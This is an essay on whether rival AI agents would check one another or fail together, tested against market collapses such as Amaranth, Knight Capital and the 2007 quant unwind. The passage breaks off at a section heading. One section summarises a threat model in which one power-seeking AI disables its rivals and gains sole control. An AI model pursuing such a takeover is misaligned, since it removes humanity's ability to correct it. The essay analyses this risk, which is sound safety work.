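# Do competing AI agents balance each other or fail together? The evidence from markets

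## The claim that rival AIs keep one another in check, and how markets can test it

The multipolar-balance argument is the claim that many competing AI systems are safer than one because they keep one another in check. It comes from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Writers in the field call a world with one dominant system unipolar, and often call that system a singleton. In a multipolar world, several or very many systems share power. The argument is mostly about AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting on their own for long stretches. Its defenders usually have in mind future agents more capable than any person.

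There is no long record of rival AI agents keeping one another in check, but financial markets offer a partial substitute. For decades, rival firms have run trading programs on the same exchanges, each tuned to beat the others, and some of the failures have been very expensive. In some cases, rivals bought what a failing trader had to sell, and the damage stopped there. In others, rivals were selling the same things at the same time or had stopped trading. The reasons for these different outcomes bear on how much safety to expect from having many competing AIs.

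### Who makes the argument

OpenAI's founders made this claim in December 2015, when they set up the company as a non-profit laboratory. They wrote in their founding statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasons in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy asked whether open AI would also arm a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. If a single AI far stronger than everything else went wrong, he said, nothing could counteract it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". According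 to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), the founders had concluded that many competing systems would act as checks and balances on each other.

Altman still held a version of this view ten years later. In San Francisco in November 2025, he said AI "could go really wrong" and hoped for "way more good AI that can counteract the bad" (Axios, *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI*, 2025). His hope concerns the amount of good AI and leaves open how it would counteract the bad.

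Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that if someone builds a badly behaved AI, smarter and better AIs will take it down, as police or armies would. His interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which would not exist in a world of freely available AI. LeCun answered that police in the United States have that legal monopoly even though plenty of people own powerful weapons. But the American arrangement still includes a police force, so his example supports combining rivalry with an enforcer rather than relying on rivalry alone.

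LeCun made a better case two months later, in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). If a hostile government built an AI to manipulate voters, he argued, its messages would go to the voters' AI assistants instead of the voters. Each assistant would be at least as smart as the attacker and would discard the messages the way a spam filter discards junk mail. He expected such parity because advances spread fast. Others reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, within three months without detailed information about how it worked, he said.

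David Brin, a science-fiction writer and futurist, offers the most developed version of this claim. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he argues that people who fear one very clever machine should give it equally clever rivals that have their own reasons to stop any one of them from dominating. He says the AIs must be independent of one another, roughly equal, and rewarded for holding each other to account, and that this is difficult to set up. His precedents are markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. He adds that people, though slower, might keep some leverage as allies whose resources could tip the balance between AI rivals.

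Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, proposed incentives to create the conditions. He argued that the top AIs need separate identities, because copies under one owner cannot be rivals. AIs that expose the faults of others should be rewarded with something they can use, such as memory and processor time. Those that grow large and behave well should get to reproduce by dividing into smaller entities, so that none becomes too large for the others to compete with. He agreed with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin (2026) held the same view in January 2026, calling reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. An early reply to him, *Friendlier AI through politics*, identified a problem that the later versions of his proposal have not solved. Brin's AIs compete politely and under civil rules, so somebody must already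 have built them not to use force on each other, which is a large part of the safety problem.

Other recent defenders are more cautious. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a funder of technology research, stresses that concentrating capability creates a single point of failure, exposed to accidents, attack and extortion. It adds that one organisation would spend less on trying to break its own systems than many developers would spend on testing each other's. The post concedes that a multipolar world might never be stable, since any member could attempt a takeover at any time. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes two kinds of multipolar world, an oligopoly of a few AIs in a semi-stable equilibrium and a "fully diluted" world of almost countless ones. Millidge expects coalitions to form against any agent nearing dominance, much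 as states have done, but also lists the risks that competition erodes the agents' values and that they fail to coordinate.

### Ten systems with one chance in ten

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new power-seeking AI of human-level generality has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity. If one such system defeats all others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of them survives, the law of large numbers implies that about 10% will be aligned, so humanity will have some advocates. A critical mass of advocates might be enough for a good outcome. Even without one, people might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. The two philosophers tentatively judge this multipolar world safer than one with a single winner. They add that long, inconclusive wars between AIs could kill human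 bystanders, and that if such wars are likely enough, the multipolar world is the more dangerous one.

A version with ten systems shows where the gain comes from. Each system is misaligned with probability 0.9. If the ten outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.35. The chance that at least one is aligned is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

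The chance rises from 10% to 65% only because the ten systems are assumed to be independent, not because any single system is safer. If they share their training data, their training method and the resulting flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 10%.

Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten systems are aligned or misaligned together, and a 70% chance that their outcomes are independent. The probability of at least one aligned system is then 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 49%. The correlation between any two systems in this example is 0.3, but the same correlation can produce a different probability. If a common training method gives all ten the same chance of being aligned, and that chance varies around 10% (following a beta distribution, a standard choice for uncertain probabilities), a correlation of 0.3 gives a probability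 of only about 36%.

LeCun's current project shows how AI assistants can be diverse without being independent. In a 2026 keynote at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he asked countries and institutions to train one global model together, each keeping its own data and exchanging only the model's parameters. Anyone could then fine-tune the shared model, or train it further, for a particular population. He wants a wide variety of assistants for the same reason people want a varied press, and the plan may well deliver variety in languages and political outlooks. But all of those assistants would be built from the same model, so any flaw in it that survived fine-tuning would appear in every one of them, including those their owners relied on to catch it.

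If each of ten independent systems has a 90% chance of being misaligned, at least one of them almost certainly is. The probability that all ten are aligned is one in ten billion. In the 65% of cases where at least one system is aligned, there is only one about six times out of ten, and it faces nine misaligned systems. One aligned system helps only if it can restrain the rest. *Resilience via fragmented power* makes the same point about any world where many people can build AI. It argues that someone will inevitably create misaligned systems, so safety depends on stopping them, which takes something like a police force or an immune system.

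Restraint also has to arrive in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with two systems, the second starting some time after the first. Call the delay the lag. The first system needs a certain time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the second needs a certain time to prepare a defence. Both take equally long to become capable of either, so that period cancels out. The first system ends up alone whenever

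attack time < lag + defence time.

The defender must make up for both its late start and the time it needs to prepare. In one illustration, the lag is months, attack and defence take days, and defence is expected to take about half as long as attack. The assumed probabilities still give at least a 92% chance that only one system is left. The inputs are invented, so the 92% is not a forecast, but the illustration does suggest a different reading of LeCun's AlphaGo example. Imitating a system within three months is quick by industry standards but very slow if an attack takes a week. Slate Star Codex made a similar objection in 2015, arguing that a sudden jump in ability would make widely shared AI useless as a defence.

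### How correlation shrinks a crowd

In the thought experiment, each AI is either aligned or not, but traders and forecasters are usually wrong by degrees. For errors of that kind, an exact formula gives how much a crowd improves on one member.

Let N agents estimate the same quantity, say the value of a share. Each agent's error averages zero and has variance σ², where variance is the average of the squared error. Every pair of errors has correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step. To find the variance of the average error, add up the N individual variances and the N(N − 1) pair terms, each worth ρσ², and divide by N². The result simplifies to

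variance of the average = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second term, the correlation floor ρσ², because it doesn't depend on N.

The same formula converts a correlated crowd into an equivalent independent one. A group of n fully independent agents has an average error with variance σ²/n. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent agents:

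effective number = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If the errors of 100 agents have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their estimates is about as accurate as averaging those of 3.3 independent agents, since 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3. Suppose each of 100 traders typically misjudges a share's value by $10. If their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by $1. At a correlation of 0.3, it is off by about $5.54, and adding 900 similar traders reduces that error by about six cents.

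| Number of agents | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.05, which is easy to miss in noisy data, limits a crowd of any size to the equivalent of 20 independent members. We therefore can't tell much about safety from the number of AI systems, or of companies that make them, without also knowing how much their mistakes overlap.

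The formula assumes that every pair has the same, fixed correlation, but real groups contain clusters and their correlations change. It also describes only a group's average, and a group with a poor average can still contain the one member able to stop a particular disaster.

The multipolar-balance argument therefore has to cover two kinds of failure. In a single failure, one agent goes wrong for reasons its rivals do not share, such as a programming mistake or a reckless bet peculiar to one firm. The rivals are healthy and can respond. In a joint failure, many agents go wrong at once because they share a position, a rule, a belief or a source of information, so the agents that were supposed to check the others are in the same trouble. A single failure can also become a joint one if the first agent's collapse damages the others. Altman's and LeCun's remarks all describe single failures, in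 which one bad actor faces a sound majority, and the argument is most convincing for these cases.

### What markets add, and the terms they need

Brin lists markets first among his precedents for rivalry that works. In the same essay, he says high-frequency trading programs are more likely than military systems to give rise to dangerous AI, because Wall Street firms design them in secret, away from scientific criticism, and for purposes he calls predatory. Both remarks concern the same exchanges, so what happened on them should help decide which remark deserves more weight.

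Markets suit the question well. The competitors are separately owned optimizers, and correcting a rival's mistake is profitable. If a faulty program sells a share worth $100 for $90, the buyer makes $10 and helps push the price back up. This is close to the reward for exposing faults that Brin wanted to build for AIs. Results are measured in money, so observers need not argue over whether a failure was serious. Exchanges also record the time, price and size of every trade, and regulators can often trace the firm behind it, so researchers can reconstruct a failure almost second by second. Markets are an imperfect match for AI, partly because a powerful AI agent might disable its rivals, which traders cannot do.

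Liquidity is how much can be bought or sold quickly without moving the price much. Price impact is how much a given amount of buying or selling moves the price, so the same sale has a larger impact in a less liquid market. Much liquidity comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference between the two prices. For example, a market maker might offer to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01, earning two cents each time it does both. Many market makers today are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. They can withdraw their offers just as quickly. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading for a time after a large price move, which gives market makers and other traders time to return.

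Leverage is the value of an investor's assets divided by her own capital. An investor who has $20 and borrows $80 to buy $100 worth of shares has a leverage of 5. If the shares fall 10%, she has $90 of shares and still owes $80, so her capital has halved to $10 and her leverage has risen to 9. If her lender allows no more than 5, she can hold only $50 of shares. She must sell $40 worth, or 44% of her shares, to repay debt, whatever she thinks they are worth. Selling assets to reduce borrowing, whether by choice or because a lender or a rule demands it, is called deleveraging.

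Her sale then has its own price impact, say another 5% drop. The $50 of shares she kept are now worth $47.50. Her debt is still $40, so her capital is $7.50, and the lender's limit allows her only $37.50 of shares. She has to sell another $10 of them. Anyone else who bought the same shares with borrowed money may have to sell that afternoon too. An investor who bought $100 of shares with only his own money has also lost money, but no lender can make him sell, and if he has cash left he can buy the shares she is selling.

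The number of investors of each kind in the market depends partly on crowding, which means that many traders hold the same positions or follow the same strategy. They often do not know this because funds keep most of their holdings and debts private. Crowding and leverage together can raise the correlation in the formula just when it does the most harm. For example, two funds that seemed to trade independently last month may sell at the same time today because both have borrowed money and own the same shares. Correlations measured on calm days may therefore overstate how many independent buyers there will be on a bad day.

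Rivals can also fail to check each other while all of them are doing well. In tacit collusion, they act as if they had agreed to restrain competition, without communicating, and customers get worse prices.

Many funds losing money on the same day is weak evidence of crowded selling, because bad economic news lowers nearly all share prices at once. If crowded selling is the cause, shares that many funds own should fall steeply, while similar shares that few of them own should fall much less. The steep falls should often be followed by a rebound when the forced sales end, because nothing has changed at the companies themselves. After a contained single failure, the records should show a heavy loss at one firm, other firms buying what it sold, and prices elsewhere close to where they had been.

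## How rivals absorbed the failures of Amaranth in 2006 and Knight Capital in 2012

Two well-documented failures were largely contained. Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund (a private investment fund open mainly to institutions and rich individuals), collapsed in September 2006 after a huge bet on natural gas. Knight Capital, a stockbroker and market maker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software fault that ran for 45 minutes. Other firms took over the positions in both cases, and neither collapse set off a chain of failures.

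### Amaranth's bet on winter gas

Amaranth traded futures, contracts that fix a price now for natural gas that the seller will deliver in a later month. Winter gas usually costs more than summer gas because Americans heat their homes with it. Traders call the price difference between two months a spread. The fund bet that spreads would widen, mainly by buying contracts for January and March 2007 and selling contracts for November 2006 and April 2007.

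*Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a staff report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations based on several million trades, found that Amaranth held as many as 100,000 natural gas contracts for a single month. That was equal to about 5% of the gas the United States uses in a year, and every one-cent change in the price gained or lost the fund $10 million. At times Amaranth held 40% of all outstanding winter contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), and 75% of those for November.

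Amaranth's positions were so large that when it tried to take some profits in May 2006, it could not find enough buyers. In the last week of the month its energy contracts lost $1.16 billion. One of its traders told the investigators that the firm thought it could get out at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars, but decided to wait. Over the next two months it bought more. In August NYMEX told the fund to cut its positions in two contracts. Amaranth complied, then rebuilt them on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a competing exchange that had no position limits and whose records NYMEX could not see.

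A rival fund hurt Amaranth more than the NYMEX exchange had. On 29 August, the last trading day for September gas, Amaranth sold about 16,000 of the contracts on ICE. Centaurus, another hedge fund, thought they were underpriced and bought about 12,000. For most of the day their trades roughly cancelled out and the price stayed fairly flat. Amaranth stopped selling soon after 1:15 p.m. because NYMEX had warned it against heavy trading near the close. Centaurus kept buying, the price rose about 60 cents in the final hour, and Amaranth lost nearly $600 million that day.

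Futures traders must deposit cash, called margin, against possible losses. Amaranth's margin requirement rose by $944 million the next day and passed $3 billion by 8 September. The fund had propped up the spreads all summer by buying whenever they dipped, and now it had no money to do so. The spread between March and April gas fell from $2.49 on 25 August to 58 cents on 21 September. The Subcommittee puts Amaranth's gas losses at over $2 billion by mid-September. On 20 September Amaranth sold its gas positions to JPMorgan Chase and to Citadel, another hedge fund, and it liquidated the rest of its $8 billion portfolio. Amaranth's founder told investors that the fund had lost about half its value since the end of August.

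Amaranth's use of futures helped to contain the damage. Every futures contract has a buyer and a seller, so each dollar Amaranth lost went to somebody else, and the traders who had bet against it gained as it ran out of cash. When a share price falls, by contrast, everyone who owns the share loses money. The margin deposits also helped, because Amaranth had put up billions of its own money before it failed.

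The Subcommittee's majority staff rejected some observers' view that Amaranth's collapse proved energy markets work because a reckless trader had ruined only itself. Their best evidence comes from the months when Amaranth was making money. The Municipal Gas Authority of Georgia, whose rules required it to fix part of its winter gas price in advance, estimated that its customers paid $18 million more than the gas turned out to be worth. MotherRock, a $300 million hedge fund, had bet that the March–April spread was too wide. On 31 July, heavy buying by Amaranth helped push that spread up by 72 cents in a day. MotherRock could not meet its margin call and closed soon afterwards. Seven weeks later the spread had narrowed, as MotherRock had bet it would, to less than 60 cents.

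Other traders had thought the spreads "ridiculous" for months, but many were afraid to bet against a fund that could move prices so far. Rivals corrected the mispricing only after Amaranth ran short of money.

How far Amaranth caused the high prices is still disputed. The Subcommittee's minority staff thought the fund may at times have been responding to the market, and that prices may have fallen because hurricane season was ending quietly and forecasters expected a warm winter. *Did Amaranth's absolute, relative and extreme positions affect natural gas futures prices* reports that Marthinsen and Gai found no convincing evidence that changes in the fund's positions helped to predict later changes in gas prices. This is evidence against a steady day-to-day effect, but weaker evidence against an effect on single days such as 31 July, when Amaranth accounted for almost 70% of NYMEX trading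 in the March and April contracts.

### The old code on Knight's eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces Knight's fault back nine years.

Knight's order router split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop sending orders.

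In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work.

When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them run Power Peg too. From 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15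 billion of 74 others that it would have to buy back. It eventually lost about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

Each of those 4 million trades needed someone on the other side. Other traders sold to Knight at rising prices and bought from it at falling ones. The SEC found that in 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that stocks Knight bought heavily rose by about 4% during the glitch, while those it sold heavily fell by a similar amount. Prices took one day to return to normal, but large investors, who had no part in the mistake, paid more to trade these stocks for over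 a week.

Rivals limited the fault's effect on prices, but Knight's own staff stopped the fault itself, after 45 minutes. A trader selling shares to Knight for more than they were worth had no reason to warn the firm.

The loss left Knight with less capital than regulators require. Outside investors put in new money within days, and in July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm. Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-speed trading, describes the merger as a rescue. Knight also paid $12 million to settle charges in the SEC's first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to block erroneous orders before they reach the market (SEC, 2013).

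### Why rivals had the money and the motive

Only Knight's software had the faulty counter, so its competitors' programs worked normally throughout. Amaranth's rivals traded the same gas with the same public data on storage and weather, but many of them had reached the opposite conclusion about the spreads. In both cases, the firms that took the other side did not need to sell what the failing firm was selling.

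The failures were also small compared with rivals' spare capital. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales nearly balanced, leaving it a net buyer of only about $350 million of shares, so it put little pressure on the stock market as a whole. Amaranth was far larger relative to its market, and finding a buyer took several days of what the Subcommittee calls frantic negotiations.

Correcting the error was also profitable, so nobody had to order Centaurus to buy September gas or ask traders to sell Knight its overpriced shares. JPMorgan's motives were more mixed. It was Amaranth's clearing firm and faced losses of its own if the fund could not pay. Part of the absorption therefore came from a firm that market rules had already made responsible for the fund's trades on the exchanges.

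### Selling ahead of a distressed rival

A rival with spare money can sometimes do better than buy at once. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, model a market in which one large trader must sell and the others know it. Long-term investors will take whatever the large traders sell, but only at a lower price. The price at any moment is

price = μ − λ(S − X),

where μ is what the asset will be worth in the end, S is the number of shares in existence, X is the number the large traders hold, and λ is how far the price falls for each share they sell.

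In their worked example, μ is 140, S is 40 and λ is 1. Two funds each hold 8 shares and have enough capital to hold 10. The price, taken here in dollars, starts at 140 − (40 − 16) = $116. One fund is distressed and must sell everything. If the healthy fund waited, the price would fall to $108 and the distressed fund would get an average of $112 a share. Instead, the healthy fund sells its 8 shares at the same time, so the price falls to $100 and the distressed fund gets an average of $108. The healthy fund then buys 10 shares as the price recovers to $110.

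The healthy fund ends up with 10 shares either way. Waiting and then buying 2 shares would have cost it $218. Instead, it sells 8 shares for $864 and buys 10 for $1,050, a net cost of $186. It saves $32, and the distressed fund loses the same amount, $4 on each of 8 shares.

The price overshoots less when there are more rivals, because each wants to start buying before the others do. In the example with one predator, the price falls $10 below the level where it later settles. With two healthy funds and one in distress, it falls about $3.33 below that level, and with 18 healthy and 9 distressed funds of the same total size, about 26 cents. This effect is consistent with the multipolar-balance argument.

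In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, enough idle capital prevents predation. If one of ten funds is in distress, the other nine start buying immediately provided each has more than a ninth of its capacity unused. But idle capital earns nothing in ordinary times, so if there is a 10% chance that one of the ten will get into difficulty, each fund keeps only about 1% of its capacity free. Predation can also spread the distress, because the lower price may push other funds below the level of wealth at which they too must sell. In another example, a shock to one of six funds may bring down three more or none, depending on how many failures the funds expect.

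Amaranth fits the first half of this story better than the second. Other traders learned from its losses in May who held the giant position, and one said he knew it would eventually implode. The fund was also very large compared with its possible buyers, which makes predation profitable. In mid-September, Amaranth asked Centaurus to bid for some of its positions. Centaurus's head, John Arnold, offered 45 to 60 cents for the March–April spread, which had last closed at $1.15.

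Predatory trading should push a price below its proper level and then let it rebound. Four days after Arnold's bid, the spread was at 58 cents, within the range he had offered, and the Subcommittee describes the fall as a return to more normal levels. Selling an overpriced asset is an ordinary price correction, even if it ruins a fund that holds it. The spike on 29 August is more suspicious, because investigators found no change in supply or demand that explained it. But Centaurus said it was buying because September gas was cheap compared with gas in the physical market, and Amaranth was not yet a forced seller. The evidence shows rivals putting pressure on a weakened fund, but not the sale and repurchase that define predatory trading.

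MotherRock's failure more closely matches another result in the paper, that a trader can gain by triggering a rival's crisis. Several traders told the Subcommittee that Amaranth had "killed" MotherRock, although that does not prove Amaranth intended to. If they were right, Amaranth, which others eventually brought down, had first driven out a competitor that was correctly betting against it.

The two cases show that a very large failure can stay confined to one firm if other firms have money and do not need to sell the same assets. Neither shows what happens when those conditions are not met. Both cases stand out because they ended well, so they cannot be used to estimate how often rivals contain a failure.

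## How similar funds sold together in August 2007

From Tuesday 7 to Thursday 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. Nearly all of them were quantitative funds, which used computers to choose shares by statistical patterns in past prices and company accounts. They invested mainly in easily traded shares, not in the American mortgage loans that were going bad that summer. By the following week, newspapers were reporting losses of 5% to 30% for the month. MIT Technology Review's *The Blow-Up* (2007) describes about 200 quantitative finance specialists crowding into a conference room at Merrill Lynch's headquarters on the evening of 8 August.

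Many of the quant funds' rivals were selling that week. Such rivals would normally have been good buyers, as the rivals of Amaranth and Knight were, because many of their programs bought shares that had fallen too far.

### A simulated trader that detects forced selling

Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so two researchers at MIT built a simple imitation of one and ran it on the public record of prices. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a "contrarian" strategy that buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners short. Selling short means borrowing a share and selling it, in the hope of buying it back later for less. The amount the strategy puts into share i on day t is

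wᵢ,ₜ = −(Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − Rₘ,ₜ₋₁)/N,

where Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ,ₜ₋₁ is the average return of all N shares that day, and a negative amount is a short sale. If the average share rose 1% yesterday, the strategy shorts a share that rose 3% and buys the same amount of one that fell 1%. Purchases and short sales always balance, so a rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancels out. Funds built this way call themselves market-neutral.

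The strategy makes money when the price gaps that opened between stocks yesterday close, as they usually do. It is a crude form of market making, because a hurried seller pushes a price too low and the buyer profits when it recovers. The strategy loses money when yesterday's losers keep falling, which can happen when an investor sells a large portfolio over several days. A sudden loss in the simulation is therefore a sign of heavy selling, even if no fund has disclosed any.

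Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to about 3,600 US shares. The first column of returns below assumes that a fund buys $1 of shares and shorts another $1 for each dollar of its own capital. The second assumes $4 of each, which makes every gain or loss four times as large. Khandani and Lo call this 8:1 leverage because they count both the $4 bought and the $4 shorted.

| Date in August 2007 | Return without extra leverage | Return at 8:1 leverage |
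| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Over the whole week, the strategy without extra leverage lost only 0.43%, an ordinary loss. A leveraged fund's result depended on whether it could keep its positions until Friday. A fund that started Tuesday with $100 and kept its leverage at 8:1 throughout would have had about $75 on Thursday evening and $93 on Friday evening. If it had halved its leverage on Thursday evening, it would have finished with about $84, and if it had sold everything then, with about $75.

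In 2006 the strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 0.52%. On that basis, the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations and Friday's gain was 11.4. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If the funds' risk models had been right, moves of that size would essentially never happen. Khandani and Lo suggest the models left out the funds' own effect on prices. The models' risk estimates came from years when nobody had tried to sell a large part of this strategy at once.

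### Who sold first

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that the losses began when someone very quickly sold one or more large market-neutral portfolios. The seller was probably a firm with several kinds of investment, such as a bank's trading desk, that had lost money on mortgage-related loans. Those loans had become hard to sell, so the firm raised cash by selling shares instead. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had shorted. Those funds then cut their own positions, some because they had reached preset loss limits, which caused further losses on 8 and 9 August.

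The wider market offers some of the best evidence for this account. Khandani and Lo checked nine indexes of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and volatility, and found nothing remarkable on 7 or 8 August. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on both days. General bad news therefore cannot explain the first two days of losses. The S&P 500 fell nearly 3% on the 9th, which Khandani and Lo attribute partly to ordinary share funds that had also begun to reduce risk.

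Khandani and Lo also checked whether the losses were larger in the shares that large quantitative funds were most likely to hold. These were probably shares in mid-sized companies, because the smallest companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and the strategy earned little on the largest. When they sorted companies into ten groups by size, the strategy lost between 8.1% and 9.3% in three days on four groups between the extremes, compared with 6.85% on all shares together. The difference is modest but in the direction the hypothesis implies.

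Friday's rebound supports the same conclusion, because prices would have had no reason to return if the statistical patterns behind the strategy had stopped working. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) compares the path of a similar strategy that month with the path predicted by Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model of predatory trading. Both paths fall steeply and then recover. Frightened or forced sellers would produce the same shape as predators, so the resemblance does not establish the sellers' motives.

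In a follow-up also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tested the hypothesis with records of individual trades. They ranked 1,500 companies by five measures that quantitative funds commonly use. Three compared share price with accounting value, earnings or cash flow, and two used recent growth in share price or earnings. A typical fund would buy shares at one end of a ranking and short those at the other. If such funds were closing these positions, shares at both ends should have traded unusually heavily.

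Before July 2007, the rankings had never explained as much as 5% of the differences between shares in trading activity on any day. In early August they explained more than 10%. On 8 August they also explained 13.9% of the differences in returns, the most on any day the study covered that year. This is fairly direct evidence of crowding, because it separates the shares these funds favoured from the rest of the market on the same day.

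Khandani and Lo also found signs in the trade records that the episode began earlier than previously thought, with funds selling gradually through July. They identified a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. The large losses of the next three days followed weeks of smaller sales that had attracted little notice.

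In their follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo add a second cause: market makers may have withdrawn on 8 August. They simulated a faster contrarian strategy that traded every five minutes. It made an average of 0.04% to 0.07% per trade on each of the first three days of August, but lost 0.19% per trade on the 8th. Hedge funds that made markets in this way had no duty to continue, and Khandani and Lo conjecture that some stopped. The timing only partly fits this explanation. Their measure of price impact was already 50% higher on 26 July than at the start of the month, and its next sudden jump came on 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal.

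Prices, trading volumes and the losses that some funds reported to investors are on record. Khandani and Lo inferred almost everything else, including the first seller, its reasons for selling and the leverage of the other funds. They say they had no access to any fund's trading or borrowing records. They also allow that the losses may have begun when several quantitative managers prudently chose to reduce their leverage at the same time, without realising how many others held the same shares. The crowding would matter just as much then, but no fund would have had to fail or run short of cash to start the losses.

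In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. They withdrew that remark in 2008 because they had come to think even the traders directly involved may not have understood the wider situation.

### How competition filled the trade

The contrarian strategy had been growing less profitable for years. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. Actual funds could not have earned these returns, because trading thousands of shares every day is very expensive. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to better technology, calmer markets and a growing number of competitors. By the start of 2007, hedge funds in the two relevant categories of one industry database managed more than $160 billion.

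Investors still expected the returns they were used to, and a fund could supply them by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculated the leverage that would have kept the strategy's average return at its 1998 level:

required leverage = 2 × (average return in 1998)/(average return now).

The 2 is there because the strategy without extra leverage counts as 2:1. The leverage ratio comes to about 7.8 for 2006 and 9.0 for 2007, which is the basis for the 8:1 in the simulation. The 8:1 is an estimate of what funds needed, not a record of what they borrowed, although the follow-up paper reports that ratios from 4:1 to 10:1 were quite common.

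Khandani and Lo call this growth in borrowing an arms race, and no manager could easily stop it alone. If all funds agreed to borrow less, each could gain by secretly borrowing more. A fund that borrowed less would report lower returns than its rivals in every year without a crisis.

The funds had also arrived at similar portfolios without necessarily copying one another. They searched the same historical data and tended to find the same profitable patterns. Many also used the same few commercial programs to measure risk and choose how much of each share to hold. A new fund with its own staff and code could easily end up owning much the same shares as existing funds.

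Funds that trade on the same patterns can lose money together even if the patterns are real. Khandani and Lo imagine that many funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, the odd-numbered shares fall, the even-numbered ones rise, and all the other funds lose money. The loss depends on how many funds follow the rule and how fast one of them leaves, not on how good the rule is.

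The economist Jeremy Stein's *Presidential Address* (2009) gives two warnings about professional investors. In the first, he argues that for many strategies, which he calls "unanchored", investors cannot know how many others are entering the same trade at that moment, so they often can't tell when it is too crowded to keep buying. Suppose two shares give their owners the same rights, but one costs $100 and the other $95. A trader who buys the cheaper one can watch the gap close and stop when it has gone. A trader who buys whatever has risen over the past year has no such guide, and each new buyer pushes the price up, which makes the trade look better.

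Stein's second warning is about leverage. When a fund decides how much to borrow, it considers its own risk but not the losses its forced sales would cause to others who own the same assets. Borrowing that is sensible for each fund can therefore make a severe crash more likely for all of them. Stein concludes that rules on how much capital investors must hold may sometimes help.

Competition in this market failed to provide independent checks and also increased the risk. In the formula for correlated errors, adding similar agents leaves the correlation floor unchanged. Here, each new fund also added to the number of shares that might all be sold in the same week, and by reducing everyone's profits, it encouraged the other funds to borrow more.

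### The traders who copied Long-Term Capital

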